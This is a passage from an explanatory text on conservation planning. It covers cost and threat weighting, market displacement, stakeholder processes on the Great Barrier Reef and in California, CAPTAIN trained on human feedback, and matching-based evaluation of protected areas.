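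Price is only half of value for money, however, because a cheap site may be one that nobody intends to develop. Withey, Lawler and colleagues (2012), in *Maximising return on conservation investment in the conterminous USA*, added that threat to the calculation. They used range maps for 1,066 mammals, birds and amphibians in 3,048 counties. For each county they measured how fast people had converted natural land between 1992 and 2001, and assumed that the rate would continue for a century. They then estimated how many species losses a purchase of 1,000 hectares would prevent:

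losses averted = k[(S + 1,000)^0.2 − S^0.2].

Here S is the number of hectares in the county that are already protected or face no threat, and k is a constant fitted to the county's size and number of species. The power of 0.2 comes from the species–area relationship, so the first hectares of safe land count most.

Take two invented counties of 100,000 hectares with 300 species each, so that k is 30 for both:

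| | Threatened county | Mostly safe county |
|---|---|---|
| Land already safe | 1,000 ha | 50,000 ha |
| Price of 1,000 ha | $5 million | $1 million |
| Species per $1 million | 60 | 300 |
| Losses averted by the purchase | 17.8 | 1.0 |
| Losses averted per $1 million | 3.6 | 1.0 |

A planner who ranks counties by species per dollar buys in the mostly safe county, even though buying in the more expensive, threatened county would avert more losses per dollar.

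Withey and colleagues compared three rules for choosing land: richness alone, richness per dollar, and losses averted per dollar. Each rule selected 1,000 hectares at a time until every species had a minimum share of its range protected, which ranged from 1% to 20%. At every level, the median number of losses averted was at least 1.7 species higher under losses averted per dollar than under richness alone, and at least 2.9 higher than under richness per dollar. The plans based on richness per dollar cost less in total, but much of the land they selected faced no threat. Adding prices to an objective that ignored threat favored cheap, safe land, much as it did with CAPTAIN when its reward was area.

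The comparison favours the full rule because Withey and colleagues judged all three rules by the quantity that only the full rule maximized. Their formula also estimates how many species a purchase would save without accounting for which species live on the land. But the main fault of richness per dollar is that it can select land under no threat, and this fault doesn't depend on their formula.

### How far to trust the cost data

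In *Inclusion of costs in conservation planning depends on limited datasets and hopeful assumptions* (2014), Paul Armsworth reviewed the cost estimates behind claims of large savings. He argues that estimates need to preserve how costs vary with other quantities in the plan. If the sites with the most species were also the cheapest, a planner would choose them without any cost data, so the data would save nothing. The savings are larger when the sites with the most species are expensive and those with slightly fewer are much cheaper. A cost map that gets this relationship wrong can therefore exaggerate or hide the savings, even if its average price is correct.

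Planners often use farmland prices because they lack records of what conservation buyers paid. These prices help predict the cost of a reserve but are a poor substitute for it. Researchers seldom publish better figures. Mongabay's *Conservation costs are rarely reported, making it difficult to prioritize funding* (2022) describes a study of nearly 2,000 papers on conservation actions, of which 13.3% gave any costs and 8.8% gave total costs. The optimizer's curse also applies here, because a solver favours sites whose costs the planner has underestimated, so the final bill will tend to exceed the forecast.

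Some conservationists have hoped that cost data would reduce arguments over which species or habitats matter most. If prices vary much more than ecological value, people with different priorities might buy the same cheap places. Withey and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this idea. Armsworth, Jackson and colleagues tested it in *Factoring economic costs into conservation planning may not improve agreement over priorities* and were more doubtful. Planners therefore can't rely on cost data to resolve disagreements about what to protect.

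### Effects with a price of zero

An effect that planners leave out of the objective has no weight, so the solver will cause any amount of it to save a dollar. One such effect is how landowners and businesses respond to the plan. Lim (2017) notes that conservation policies often don't account for these market feedbacks, which can undermine the policies' purpose.

A 2006 paper by Armsworth, Gretchen Daily, Peter Kareiva and James Sanchirico modelled how conservation purchases affect the land market. When a land trust buys sites that builders wanted, less land remains for building and its price rises. This makes the trust's next purchase more expensive and gives owners of unprotected land more reason to sell to a developer. Some developers also want to build beside a reserve because buyers like the view. According to Resources for the Future's *To Avoid Harm, Land Trusts Must Consider Market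 Forces*, the danger is greatest when reserves attract development nearby and the land outside them has high ecological value.

A simple market model shows what determines the size of the displacement. Suppose a reserve removes a small part of the supply of cleared land. For each 1% rise in price, owners elsewhere clear *e*% more, and buyers want *d*% less. The price rises until these two responses together make up for the missing land, so the share of clearing that moves elsewhere is

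e / (e + d).

If owners and buyers respond equally strongly to price, half of the clearing moves elsewhere. If owners respond three times as strongly as buyers, three-quarters of it moves. If buyers want the same amount of land at any price, all of the clearing moves.

The harm from displaced clearing depends on where it moves as well as how much of it moves. For example, a reserve might prevent the clearing of 100 hectares but push 60 hectares of clearing onto land where each hectare is worth twice as much to wildlife. The gain is 100 and the loss is 120, so wildlife would be better off without the reserve. A planner who counted only what happened inside the reserve would still record a complete success.

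Fishing boats can move in the same way. If a closed area used to receive 30% of a fleet's effort and every boat keeps fishing as much as before, effort in the remaining waters rises by 43%. If the closed area received only 5%, effort elsewhere rises by about 5%. A residual reserve displaces little fishing only because little fishing took place there before it closed.

Planners seldom have a reliable local figure to put in the formula. In England, developers can compensate for damage by paying landowners to improve habitat elsewhere, mostly on arable land and poor-quality grassland. This may reduce harvests on that land and shift food production elsewhere. *Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market* describes the wider displacement as complex and poorly understood. An uncertain effect still needs a range of plausible values, because leaving it out of the formula assumes that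 it is zero.

Planners can also reduce the displacement itself. *Characterising the spatial distribution of opportunities and constraints for land sparing* recommends linking protection to higher yields on existing farmland, which would replace some of the lost production. But higher yields can encourage farmers to clear more land by making farming more profitable, so the remaining habitat needs protection too. In a modelling study, *Spatial conservation planning with ecological and economic feedback effects*, Larrosa, Carrasco and colleagues found that including feedbacks in the plan improved both social and ecological outcomes.

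### Finding a bad exchange rate

The simplest check is to state each rate in words. If cost is in thousands of dollars and boundary is in kilometres, setting *b* to 0.5 means that shortening the boundary by one kilometre is worth up to $500. The people who build and patrol the fences can say whether that is reasonable. If each kilometre costs them $20,000 over the life of the plan, *b* should be about 20.

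For every missed target, the planner can also work out the lowest-cost way to meet it. If a plan costs 250 and could include a missing species for another 2, the penalty for missing that species was probably too low.

Some bad rates come from how the planner divides the map. A Canadian marine planning team used squares 2 km wide near the coast and 4 km wide farther out. To test for bias, it created an artificial feature that filled every square completely, and set *b* to zero. Neither size should have been favored, but Marxan chose the small squares at nearly twice the rate of the large ones, so the team stopped using two sizes. It used a similar artificial feature to check whether the boundary term was pushing reserves away from the edge of the map, and reduced the weight on outer edges in steps until the bias disappeared, at 6.25% of the original value.

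Removing one group of features at a time shows which targets account for most of the cost. In an example from Ardron and colleagues, leaving out common plants or common vertebrates made no difference to the cost, but leaving out threatened vertebrates reduced it significantly. Leaving out threatened plants reduced the cost much more when the planners minimized a socioeconomic cost index than when they minimized area. Those planners would have gained most from checking the threatened species' maps and targets.

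When an effect has no agreed price, planners can calculate the value at which their decision would change. In the 100-hectare reserve example, where displaced clearing does twice the damage, the reserve helps wildlife only if less than half of the clearing moves elsewhere. Planners don't need to know the exact share, only whether it is likely to be above or below half.

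## Bringing in the people a plan affects

A planner can work out a break-even value only for an effect that somebody has noticed. People who fish a reef or graze a valley know of effects that planners' maps don't show, such as the loss of a safe anchorage or of access to a burial ground. They also disagree with planners, and with one another, about which losses are fair. On the Great Barrier Reef and off California, planners mostly relied on scientists to set minimum requirements for nature, and then on the people affected to argue about which of the many possible layouts to adopt. This was simpler than trying to put all the effects and disagreements into the formula.

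### Rezoning the Great Barrier Reef

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA) divides its park, an area almost the size of Japan, into zones with different rules. Until 2004, no-take zones, which ban fishing, covered about 4.6% of the park. Most were on coral reefs or in remote places. Seagrass beds, sponge gardens, muddy seabed and other habitats made up 94% of the park, but no-take zones covered about 3% of them. Experts divided the reef into 70 bioregions, and GBRMPA's *Zoning Plan for the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Regulatory Impact Statement* found that only 14 had adequate protection.

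An independent committee of scientists wrote 11 principles for a new network. GBRMPA's *Biophysical Operational Principles* gives them in full, with some exceptions for unusual bioregions. In short, planners should:

1. Make each no-take zone at least 20 km across at its narrowest, except along the coast.
2. Prefer a few large zones to many small ones.
3. Place several zones in each bioregion, usually three or four, to spread the risk.
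4. Include whole reefs, never parts of them.
5. Include at least three reefs, and 20% of the reef area and perimeter, in each reef bioregion.
6. Include at least 20% of the area of every other bioregion.
7. Cover the variation from north to south and from the shore to the outer shelf.
8. Include a minimum share of each known habitat and community, such as 10% of shallow seagrass and about half of the best dugong habitat.
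9. Use knowledge of currents and migration to link the zones.
10. Include special or unique places.
11. Consider how people use the sea and the nearby land.

The committee stressed that its percentages were minimums, and expected the full set of principles to put 25–30% of the park in no-take zones. It recognized that many layouts would satisfy the principles, and left the choice among them to consultation with park users and with Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples with ancestral ties to the area.

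A second committee wrote four social principles. Planners were to fit the zones around people's activities and values, recognize social costs and benefits, work with existing management and tenure, and choose zones that the public would accept and rangers could enforce. None of these principles included a number, so planners could reject a layout for having only 19% of a bioregion but had no test for when a fishing town had lost too much. The biological minimums therefore stayed out of the bargaining, but fishers had no guaranteed minimum.

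GBRMPA asked for comments before it drew any zones, and received 10,190 submissions in 2002. It published a draft plan in June 2003, received another 21,500 submissions, and produced a revised plan that November. It held about 1,000 meetings and information sessions during the process, according to GBRMPA's *The Representative Areas Programme*. Staff read every submission and coded it by theme. The second round of submissions included about 5,800 maps.

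PANORAMA's *Written public submissions during the planning* reports that some people cross-hatched the entire map and claimed to fish all of it. Anyone who expects planners to spare the places they mark has good reason to mark everything, but such a map can't help a planner choose between two reefs. GBRMPA used a smaller form in the second round, and it drew more useful comments.

Planners used adapted reserve-selection software to generate alternative layouts from biological, social and economic data. Marxan's developers, Ian Ball and Hugh Possingham, co-wrote the main scientific account, *Establishing representative no-take areas in the Great Barrier Reef* (Fernandes, Day and colleagues, 2005). Staff also built an accounting system that compared the zones with the principles. Every part of the draft was open to change, so planners could move a boundary to spare a fishing spot as long as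 the bioregion kept its minimum. The final plan took effect in July 2004 and put just over 33% of the park in no-take zones, more than the scientists had expected from their minimums. The area open to all reasonable uses fell from 78% of the park to 34%.

McCook, Ayling and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive management of the Great Barrier Reef*, report that the total weight of coral trout, the main catch of the reef's line fishery, doubled within two years on some newly closed reefs. On most of the inshore reefs that divers had surveyed before the change, trout increased in the closed areas and declined little in the open ones, so boats crowding onto the open reefs can't explain much of the difference. Other fishing rules changed at the same time, which makes the effect of zoning harder to isolate, and three of the review's authors worked for GBRMPA.

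The same review found signs of poaching. In surveys of older zones in the central part of the park, grey reef sharks were about eight times as abundant on no-entry reefs as on fished reefs. Numbers in no-take zones, which boats may enter, were in between. No-entry zones are far easier to police, so illegal fishing may explain part of the difference between no-entry and no-take zones. Zoning also can't prevent marine heatwaves, which have bleached much of the reef's coral several times since 2016.

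Many of the newly closed coral reefs had been heavily fished, whereas the soft-seabed closures described earlier hardly affected trawling. The 20% rule set how much of each bioregion to close but left open which part. The aim of sparing existing users favoured closing the less fished parts, and public consultation probably strengthened that tendency, because more people would object to closing a good fishing ground than a place nobody fishes.

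### Why California discarded its first maps

California's Marine Life Protection Act of 1999 required the state to redesign its marine protected areas, which then covered about 0.2% of state waters. A team of scientists drew one set of maps showing possible closures, and in 2001 the state took them to public meetings as a starting point.

The meetings went badly. Letters asking fishers for information had gone out too late to affect the maps, according to MPA News, a newsletter on marine protected areas. Fishers complained that the state was ignoring their interests. Karen Garrison, whose organization had helped get the law passed, said that a single set of maps made people fear the state had already decided. Officials scrapped the maps in early 2002.

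John Ugoretz, the state biologist in charge of the next attempt, described a dilemma that any planner might face. People rarely take an interest until they see a map of possible closures, and then the lines on it upset them. If planners hold back the map, they can discuss common goals first, but some conflicts will not appear until somebody draws a line. Presenting several alternatives would at least show that the choice was still open.

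Consultation alone did not solve the problem. The second attempt included regional groups of stakeholders, but the state halted it in 2003 for lack of money. In the Channel Islands off southern California, fishers, officials and environmentalists spent three years in a separate working group. According to Botsford (2014), they agreed on goals but not on a map, and two officials eventually drew up a compromise.

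The third attempt began in 2004 with money from a private foundation. Organizers divided the coast into regions and gave each of four groups a different job:

- Stakeholders, including fishers, conservationists and tribal governments, drew possible networks.
- Scientists wrote guidelines and checked each network against them.
- A task force of people experienced in public policy pressed for agreement and recommended plans.
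- The state's Fish and Game Commission made the final decision.

The guidelines required each important habitat to appear in several protected areas. Each area had to cover at least 5–10 km of coast, and preferably 10–20 km, with gaps of no more than 50–100 km between areas. The guidelines set no percentage for the whole coast, but the sizes and gaps implied a range, from about 5% for areas 5 km long with 100 km gaps to nearly 29% for areas 20 km long with 50 km gaps. Within these limits, stakeholders could move an area away from a harbour or a favourite reef. They revised their networks over three or four rounds.

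By 2013 the state had created or expanded 124 protected areas covering 16% of its waters, with fishing banned in 9.4%. Fishers in southern California still sued over the results, and Native Americans in the north resisted them. In the first region, fishers who caught spot prawns stayed out of the talks, and some of them lost all their fishing grounds. Their absence had much the same effect as a cost of zero in Marxan, because nobody in the talks had a reason to avoid those grounds. Fishers in later regions organized themselves better.

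The process produced a network that the state could adopt. The network's effect on marine life took longer to judge. Early surveys of the central coast showed some species increasing and others declining. Botsford and co-authors found no increase in three species at three sites there, although their models suggested it was too soon to expect one.

### What the software contributed

In *Striking a Balance between Biodiversity Conservation and Socioeconomic Viability*, Klein, Chan and colleagues (2008) used Marxan to estimate how much fishing would have to stop along California's central coast. They required each plan to include 30% of each of 47 features, such as kelp forest or rocky reef at a given depth. They chose the percentage themselves, based on international advice, because neither the stakeholders nor the scientists had set one.

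Their fishing data included interviews with 109 commercial fishers, who marked their grounds and indicated how important each was. If a fishery did 5% of its fishing in a square, closing that square counted as a loss of 0.05 for the fishery, whatever the fishery's size. Measuring losses as shares also removes most of the benefit of exaggeration. A fishery whose members claimed every square equally would add the same small amount to each one, so it would hardly affect which squares Marxan chose.

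| What Marxan minimized | Area protected | Length of boundary | Fishing effort lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 877 km² | 1,952 km | 31.7% |
| Fishing effort lost | 907 km² | 1,362 km | 10.6% |
| Fishing effort lost, with some sites near parks, towns and laboratories | 894 km² | 1,343 km | 10.6% |

Protecting 3.4% more area cut the loss of fishing by two-thirds, and the plan still met every habitat target. Adding sites that were convenient for visitors and researchers did not increase the loss of fishing. A fisher would therefore have been right to object that the first plan took away far more fishing than the targets required.

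The 10.6% loss is unevenly split. Commercial fishing would lose 17.2% of its effort and recreational fishing 3.9%, although Klein and co-authors had given the two equal weight. Changing the weights would have done little to narrow the gap, since even a plan designed only to spare commercial fishing reduced that sector's loss by just 1.1 percentage points.

A later version of Marxan can assign several kinds of zone, each closed to different fisheries, which gives planners more ways to share the losses. In a test on the next stretch of coast to the north, one fishery lost 18% of its value when the program minimized only the total loss. With a limit on each fishery's loss, the program found a plan in which none lost more than 9% and the total loss was about the same. Tighter limits weakened conservation. With a 5% limit, the best plan met its targets for only 80% of the habitats and other features.

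Stakeholders can argue productively about figures like these because the figures show what others would lose if each demand were met. If fishers from one harbour want to keep a reef open to fishing, the planner can lock that reef out of the reserve, run the program again, and report how much more other fisheries would lose. The stakeholders then decide whether the fishers' reasons justify the extra loss.

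Klein and colleagues assume that fishing in a closed area stops, though boats would move elsewhere, so their results are a limited guide to who would lose what. Fishers may also prefer the richest habitat, so a plan that avoids their grounds could meet every target with poorer examples of each habitat. Klein and colleagues reply that every square in the region had some fishing, so no plan could consist only of unused water. A plan could still be biased toward places where protection changes little.

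In California's actual process, stakeholders on the central coast never saw the detailed commercial data, because individual fishers' grounds were confidential. They drew networks, received general advice on reducing the harm to fishing, and tried again. Researchers used Marxan to help judge the results. Ecotrust's *New research tests effectiveness of California’s marine protected area design* (2008) describes a comparison of the four networks submitted for the central coast. The networks that fishers designed met the habitat goals with the least harm to fishing. This is some evidence that local knowledge helps. But fishers know best how to spare their own grounds, and researchers measured the harm with data from fishers. Ecotrust, a conservation organization, also collected those data for the state and co-authored the study.

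Carissa Klein told OpenChannels, a website on ocean planning, that planning software should support stakeholders, not replace them. Stakeholders still have to define the objectives, deal with whatever the software leaves out, and support the outcome. Open Education Alberta's *The Social Dimension of Reserve Design* similarly treats the best plan for biodiversity alone as a reference point. Governments seldom adopt such a plan, but comparing each compromise with it shows how much conservation would be lost.

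### The dispute over global priority maps

Planners in both cases could meet the people who would live with the result, but researchers who map priorities for the whole world can't, and their maps have drawn criticism. In 2021 Carina Wyborn and Megan Evans argued in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* that "conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping". They considered such maps technocratic and objected that the maps erase local differences.

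The criticism has a long history. Governments created some early reserves by driving people off their land, as Silvestro, Goria and colleagues recall in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The evictions were unjust, and the resentment they caused made lasting protection harder.

In 2022, Rebecca Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues replied to Wyborn and Evans in "Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales". One reason to keep a wide view is complementarity. A village can't tell from its own forest whether a frog lives anywhere else, or whether ten other villages are already protecting the same tree species. Silvestro and colleagues add that local projects often lack the money to resist mining or logging, may favour accessible places over those with the most threatened species, and can fail where war or poverty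 has weakened local institutions.

In 2020 Bernardo Strassburg and colleagues published a map in *Nature* showing where restoring land converted to farming would most help wildlife and the climate at the least cost. They estimated that restoring 15% of converted land, in the best places, could avoid 60% of expected extinctions. Forrest Fleischman and colleagues responded in 2022 that "restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people", and Strassburg's team published a reply.

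Much of the disagreement turns on what counts as a cost. Global studies commonly use the farm income that restoration would displace. Suppose two areas would be equally good for wildlife:

| | Cattle ranch | Smallholdings |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1,000 ha | 1,000 ha |
| Recorded farm income per year | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| People who depend on the land | 20 | 1,000 |

A solver that minimizes lost income would choose the smallholdings, though fifty times as many people depend on them. The income figure may also leave out food that families grow for themselves, firewood and grazing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because land that poor people use tends to look cheap when planners measure its value in sales. Adding the number of residents to the formula would correct part of the error but would not show whether the residents wanted the forest back.

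Maps of priorities often set the agenda, much as area targets do, according to Open Education Alberta, even though a global map can fairly be described as showing only where to look first. If a donor arrives with money for one marked district, people there may face a plan that seems already decided, as California's fishers did in 2001. A map that showed several alternatives for each district, and the cost of replacing it, would give residents more room to refuse. Some places have no alternative, such as the only valley where a species lives. The global view is still essential there, but it doesn't settle what to offer the valley's residents or what to do if they say no.

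### Training CAPTAIN on people's choices

In 2026 Silvestro and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches in CAPTAIN, the reinforcement-learning planner whose results depended so heavily on its reward. The program would first produce a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Local people would then comment on the plan, and the program would train again with a reward that is in essence

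total reward = R + αH.

Here R is the usual reward, such as lower extinction risk at less cost, and H is a score for how well the plan suits people. The weight α ≥ 0 sets how much H counts. The cycle would repeat until the participants found a plan satisfactory.

Most people can't give a plan a meaningful score, but they can say which of two plans they prefer. The program would use a Bradley–Terry model, which converts such choices into scores. If plans A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that someone chooses A is

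eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If 80% of people choose plan A over plan B, A's score must be about 1.4 higher than B's. With enough comparisons, the program can learn which features of a plan people like and estimate scores for plans they haven't seen. People could also mark places on a map, such as hunting grounds or sacred sites, or give their views in words, which a language model would convert into numbers.

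Silvestro and co-authors warn of *elite capture*, in which the people who are loudest, easiest to reach or most at ease with computers supply most of the feedback. The program would then learn their wishes and treat them as everyone's. Planners could give a neglected group extra weight, but an average can still hide a group that loses badly. In this example, three groups rate two plans out of 10:

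| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

Plan A has the higher average. Silvestro and colleagues would choose plan B, because they propose maximizing the satisfaction of the worst-served group. This is the minimum rule for species applied to people. A weighted average would also favour B if group 3 had more than 1.5 times the weight of each other group, but someone would have to justify that weight. Where no plan suits everyone, Silvestro and colleagues want the program to offer several acceptable plans for people to discuss.

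They would first test the system on language models playing officials and residents, to find out how much feedback it needs and how it handles contradictions. They insist that these tests can never replace consulting real people, partly because the texts used to train language models contain so little Indigenous knowledge.

Silvestro and colleagues have so far described only a design and report no trial of it with real or simulated communities. Three of the five authors are affiliated with Captain Technologies Ltd, a London company. *Large Language Models for Marine Protected Area Design and Management Planning* (2026), another recent proposal, by Sims, Maina and Tuda, is also conceptual. The Australian and Californian processes therefore remain much better evidence of what works, even though both were slow and expensive.

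### Groups, rights and consent

The worst-off rule protects only the groups that somebody has listed. Suppose 90 fishing boats rate a plan at 8 and 10 boats rate it at 0 because it closes their only grounds. If the planner treats all 100 as one group, the average is 7.2 and the plan looks acceptable. If the ten form their own group, the lowest group average is 0. California's prawn fishers were in a similar position, since few people would have noticed their losses in a total for commercial fishing. Herders who visit for one season a year are easy to miss entirely. Planners must decide whom to include before the program learns anything, and the people they leave out cannot correct the omission through the feedback.

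The rule also needs a common scale, which choices between pairs of plans don't provide. Adding 6 to both of group 3's scores in the table, making them 7 and 11, leaves the gap between the plans at 4, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choices. But the lowest score is now 7 for plan A and 6 for plan B, so the worst-off rule favours A. To prevent this, the planner has to fix a zero for every group, perhaps its situation before the plan. That choice is contentious if a group has already lost most of its land.

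A group can also gain by exaggerating under this rule. Suppose plan C would give three groups 7, 7 and 6, and plan D would give them 5, 5 and 8. If every group reports honestly, the lowest scores are 6 for C and 5 for D, so the rule selects C. If the third group claims that C is worth only 3 to it, the rule selects D, which that group prefers. Asking for choices instead of scores makes exaggeration harder, but people who understood the system could still adjust their answers, much as some anglers cross-hatched the whole reef.

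A right raises a different problem, because it is not supposed to depend on how much others would gain by violating it. Silvestro and colleagues would turn a marked sacred site into a penalty spread over the surrounding area. Suppose a plan that includes the site in a closed reserve raises R by 10 and lowers H by 4. The program will close the site whenever α is below 2.5. A larger α makes closure less likely, but a large enough gain in R will always outweigh the penalty. If the community has a right to the site, the planner should lock it out of the reserve, as with any rule that no saving would justify breaking. The community, not the planner, should draw the boundary of the locked area.

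Consent is even harder to put into a formula. What people will accept depends on what they receive in return, and Silvestro and colleagues mention shares of tourism income, payments for protecting a watershed and stronger property rights. Villagers who dislike a proposed reserve might welcome it if it came with secure title to the surrounding land, or might refuse it on any terms. Software can help them compare offers, but an accurate prediction that they would agree is not permission to go ahead. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires free, prior and informed consent before anyone relocates Indigenous peoples from their lands. To meet that standard, planners have to ask before they settle on a plan and have another ready in case the answer is no.

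## Checking a plan before and after it is carried out

While checking a plan for mistakes, a planner can also look for a backup in case a community refuses the plan, since both jobs involve rerunning the optimizer with different inputs. The checks are easiest before anyone has bought land, but some faults appear only as the agency carries out the plan. Others appear years later, when somebody compares the reserves with unprotected land.

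### Running the optimizer again

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing an input to see how much the result changes. The inputs most worth changing are those that somebody had to guess or choose, such as targets, penalties, land prices and species maps. Giakoumi and colleagues think planners do too little sensitivity analysis. They mapped the white shark's range in the Mediterranean with two statistical models that used the same data. They then used prioritizr to select priority areas covering 60% of the range under each model, with the same costs, and the selected areas differed.

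A different layout isn't necessarily a worse one, because many regions have several plans that are almost equally good. The planner also needs to know how each plan would perform if the other model were right. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Range protected if model 1 is right | Range protected if model 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from model 1 | 60% | 52% |
| Plan from model 2 | 20% | 60% |

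The plan from model 1 is safer because it protects at least 52% of the range whichever model is right. Such reruns catch plans that depend on one doubtful number but miss errors that every version shares.

Reruns also give each planning unit a *selection frequency*, the share of near-optimal plans that include it. A unit with a low frequency is usually easy to replace if its owner refuses to sell.

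Selection frequency is easy to misread as a ranking. Suppose a frog lives in only two ponds, which cost the same. Every plan needs one of them, so each appears in about half the plans. A planner who buys only the units with a frequency above 60% will buy neither pond and leave the frog unprotected. High frequencies can mislead too, since a unit may appear in every plan just because it is cheap. To check whether a unit is replaceable, the planner can lock it out and run the program again. If the cost rises by only 1%, other units can replace it at little extra cost, but if no plan can meet the targets, it is irreplaceable.

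### Looking for what the score hides

A plan that meets 190 of its 200 targets may leave the other ten features just short of their targets or with no protection. The share of targets met is 95% in both cases, so planners should report the coverage of every feature next to its target, along with the number of selected sites that contain the feature. These figures still leave out any feature that nobody has mapped.

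Planners can partly fill that gap by tracking some mapped features that the objective ignores. *An Evaluation of Marine Important Bird and Biodiversity Areas* did this with 15 planning scenarios for Australia's waters. Plans based only on habitats failed to protect the areas that experts had identified as important for birds, and plans based only on those bird areas failed to represent habitats at even a basic level. Treating every bird area as irreplaceable produced the least efficient plans, so the study recommends giving bird areas their own target, like any other feature.

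That check changed the advice to planners. The Canadian marine team described earlier also changed its plan after a check, in which an artificial feature showed that Marxan favoured small squares. But once planners add a feature to the objective, it can no longer serve as an independent check, so they need to hold back another one for the next round.

People who know the region should then look at the map for absurd choices. They may recognise a "forest" as a pine plantation, or know that a farmer has drained a wetland since the last survey. They are less reliable about places they rarely visit, and some may defend a site because they have studied it for years. The planner should ask what fact makes a choice wrong, correct the data or add a constraint, and run the program again. Deleting a site by hand without rerunning the program could leave its species short of their targets, because no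 substitute would be selected.

### Buying in stages

Few agencies can buy a whole plan at once, but most planning tools select sites as if they could. Giakoumi and colleagues note that planners can run such a tool once for each period, but that this often fails to account for how delay affects species. A plan that is best when complete can be poor when half built, as an invented region of three equally expensive sites illustrates:

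| Site | Species |
|---|---|
| K | a, b, c |
| L | d, e, f |
| M | a, b, d, e |

An agency that is sure of buying two sites should choose K and L, which together cover all six species. If the money runs out after one purchase, however, K or L alone covers only three species, while M alone covers four. M followed by either of the others covers five. If *p* is the chance of a second purchase, the expected number of species is 3 + 3*p* for an agency that starts with K and 4 + *p* for one that starts with M. Starting with K, as the best complete plan requires, is therefore better only if *p* is above one half. Plans that depend on connections between sites can do even worse, because a corridor of ten sites may connect nothing if the tenth is cleared before the agency can buy it.

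The order of purchases also matters when some sites are under more threat than others. Suppose site G has ten species and a 5% chance that somebody will clear it within a year, while site H has four other species and a 60% chance. The agency can buy one now and the other next year, if nobody has cleared it. Buying G first saves 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.6 species on average, while buying H first saves 4 + 0.95 × 10 = 13.5, even though H has fewer species.

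The advice to buy H first depends on the agency having money for a second purchase next year. If every site the agency fails to buy eventually loses its species, buying H first is better only when the chance of that second purchase is above about 76%. An agency with a lower chance should buy G first.

In 2004 Eli Meir, Sandy Andelman and Hugh Possingham asked in *Ecology Letters* whether conservation planning matters "in a dynamic and uncertain world". They found that a complete, optimized plan was best if an agency could carry it out immediately. When purchases took many years and sites disappeared in the meantime, simple rules could do better, such as buying the most irreplaceable site available or even the one with the most species. This is a reason to avoid following a fixed plan for decades, but hardly a reason to give up complementarity. An agency can keep it by rerunning the optimizer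 after each round of purchases, with owned sites locked in, cleared sites locked out, and prices and surveys updated. CAPTAIN's lead over Marxan was larger when CAPTAIN bought sites this way.

Interest in a plan may also fade before the agency finishes it. McIntosh, Chapman and colleagues (2018), in *Absence of evidence for the conservation outcomes of systematic conservation planning*, describe a study of land plans in Wisconsin. Protection increased in the priority regions after the plans came out, but most of the action came within five years. A planner who expects the same should make sure the first five years of purchases would be worth having even if no more followed.

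Monitoring needs to start before the first purchase. McIntosh and colleagues list missing baseline data and the lack of a suitable comparison group among the main barriers to later evaluation. An agency can avoid both problems by surveying the sites it plans to buy and similar sites it does not plan to buy.

### Comparing reserves with similar land

Years later, the agency will want to know whether its reserves prevented any clearing. Comparing them with all unprotected land would exaggerate their effect, because reserves tend to be on land under little threat. Researchers instead use *matching*, the pairing method mentioned earlier. They list whatever could have affected both the location of reserves and the amount of clearing, such as slope, soil and distance from a road. They pair protected plots with unprotected plots that have similar values, check that the two groups are alike on average,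 and compare the amount of clearing in each.

In an invented region, slope is the only thing that matters:

| | Protected area | Share cleared | Unprotected area | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep land | 900 km² | 5% | 200 km² | 10% |
| Flat land | 100 km² | 20% | 800 km² | 50% |

Overall, people cleared 6.5% of the protected land and 42% of the unprotected land. By a simple comparison, protection saved 35.5% of the reserves' 1,000 km², or 355 km². Matching instead compares protected land with unprotected land of similar slope. Protection saved 5% of the 900 km² of steep reserves and 30% of the 100 km² of flat ones, or 45 + 30 = 75 km². The simple estimate was almost five times the matched one. The flat reserves provided 40% of the benefit from a tenth of the area.

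In 2008, Kwaw Andam and colleagues applied matching to data from Costa Rica for the years 1960 to 1997. They found that only about a tenth of the protected forest would have disappeared without protection, and that conventional comparisons overestimated the avoided deforestation by more than 65%. According to *Effectiveness of Strict vs. Multiple Use Protected Areas*, later work found that Costa Rica's parks had more effect where deforestation pressure was greater, for example near the capital. This finding supports buying threatened land first.

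Many other countries show the same pattern as Costa Rica. *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* reports that Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff studied 147 countries and found that matching lowered the estimated effect of protection in 80% of them. Protection still reduced the conversion of natural land in 75% of the countries.

The result depends heavily on which land the researchers use for comparison. *Creating Protected Areas on Public Lands* found that a simple comparison with all unprotected forest in Chile implied that 16.9% of the protected plots would have lost their forest by 2011 without protection. Comparing them only with other public land reduced the figure to 1.1%. The lower figure is more credible if the government would have kept the land anyway, and the higher one if it would have sold the land to farmers, but no statistical method can settle which it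 would have done.

The quality of the comparison also depends on how plots are paired. For Colombia, *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design* tested several ways of pairing protected and unprotected plots. On average, the best method made the two groups similar on 95% of the variables in each region, while the worst did so on only 33%. The best estimates put deforestation in the reserves 40% below that on matched land.

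Clearing displaced from a reserve can distort even a well-matched comparison. Suppose a reserve and its matched land would each have lost 20 km² of forest without protection. Protection saves 10 km² in the reserve but pushes the same amount of clearing onto the matched land. The reserve loses 10 km² and the matched land loses 30 km², so researchers credit the reserve with saving 20 km², although the total loss is 40 km² with or without protection.

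Most evaluations also measure habitat instead of species. *Protected areas on international borders show uneven conservation outcomes* acknowledges that its satellite data on forest loss miss damaged forest and forest that has lost its animals. A reserve could therefore get a perfect score by keeping all its trees, even if it had no large mammals left. A recent evaluation of Ethiopia's reserves, *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas*, measured local people's food and material wellbeing as well as land cover. It estimated that strict reserves had reduced the loss of forest cover by 25% compared with matched land, though the uncertainty range almost included zero.

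### Did the plans change what people protected?

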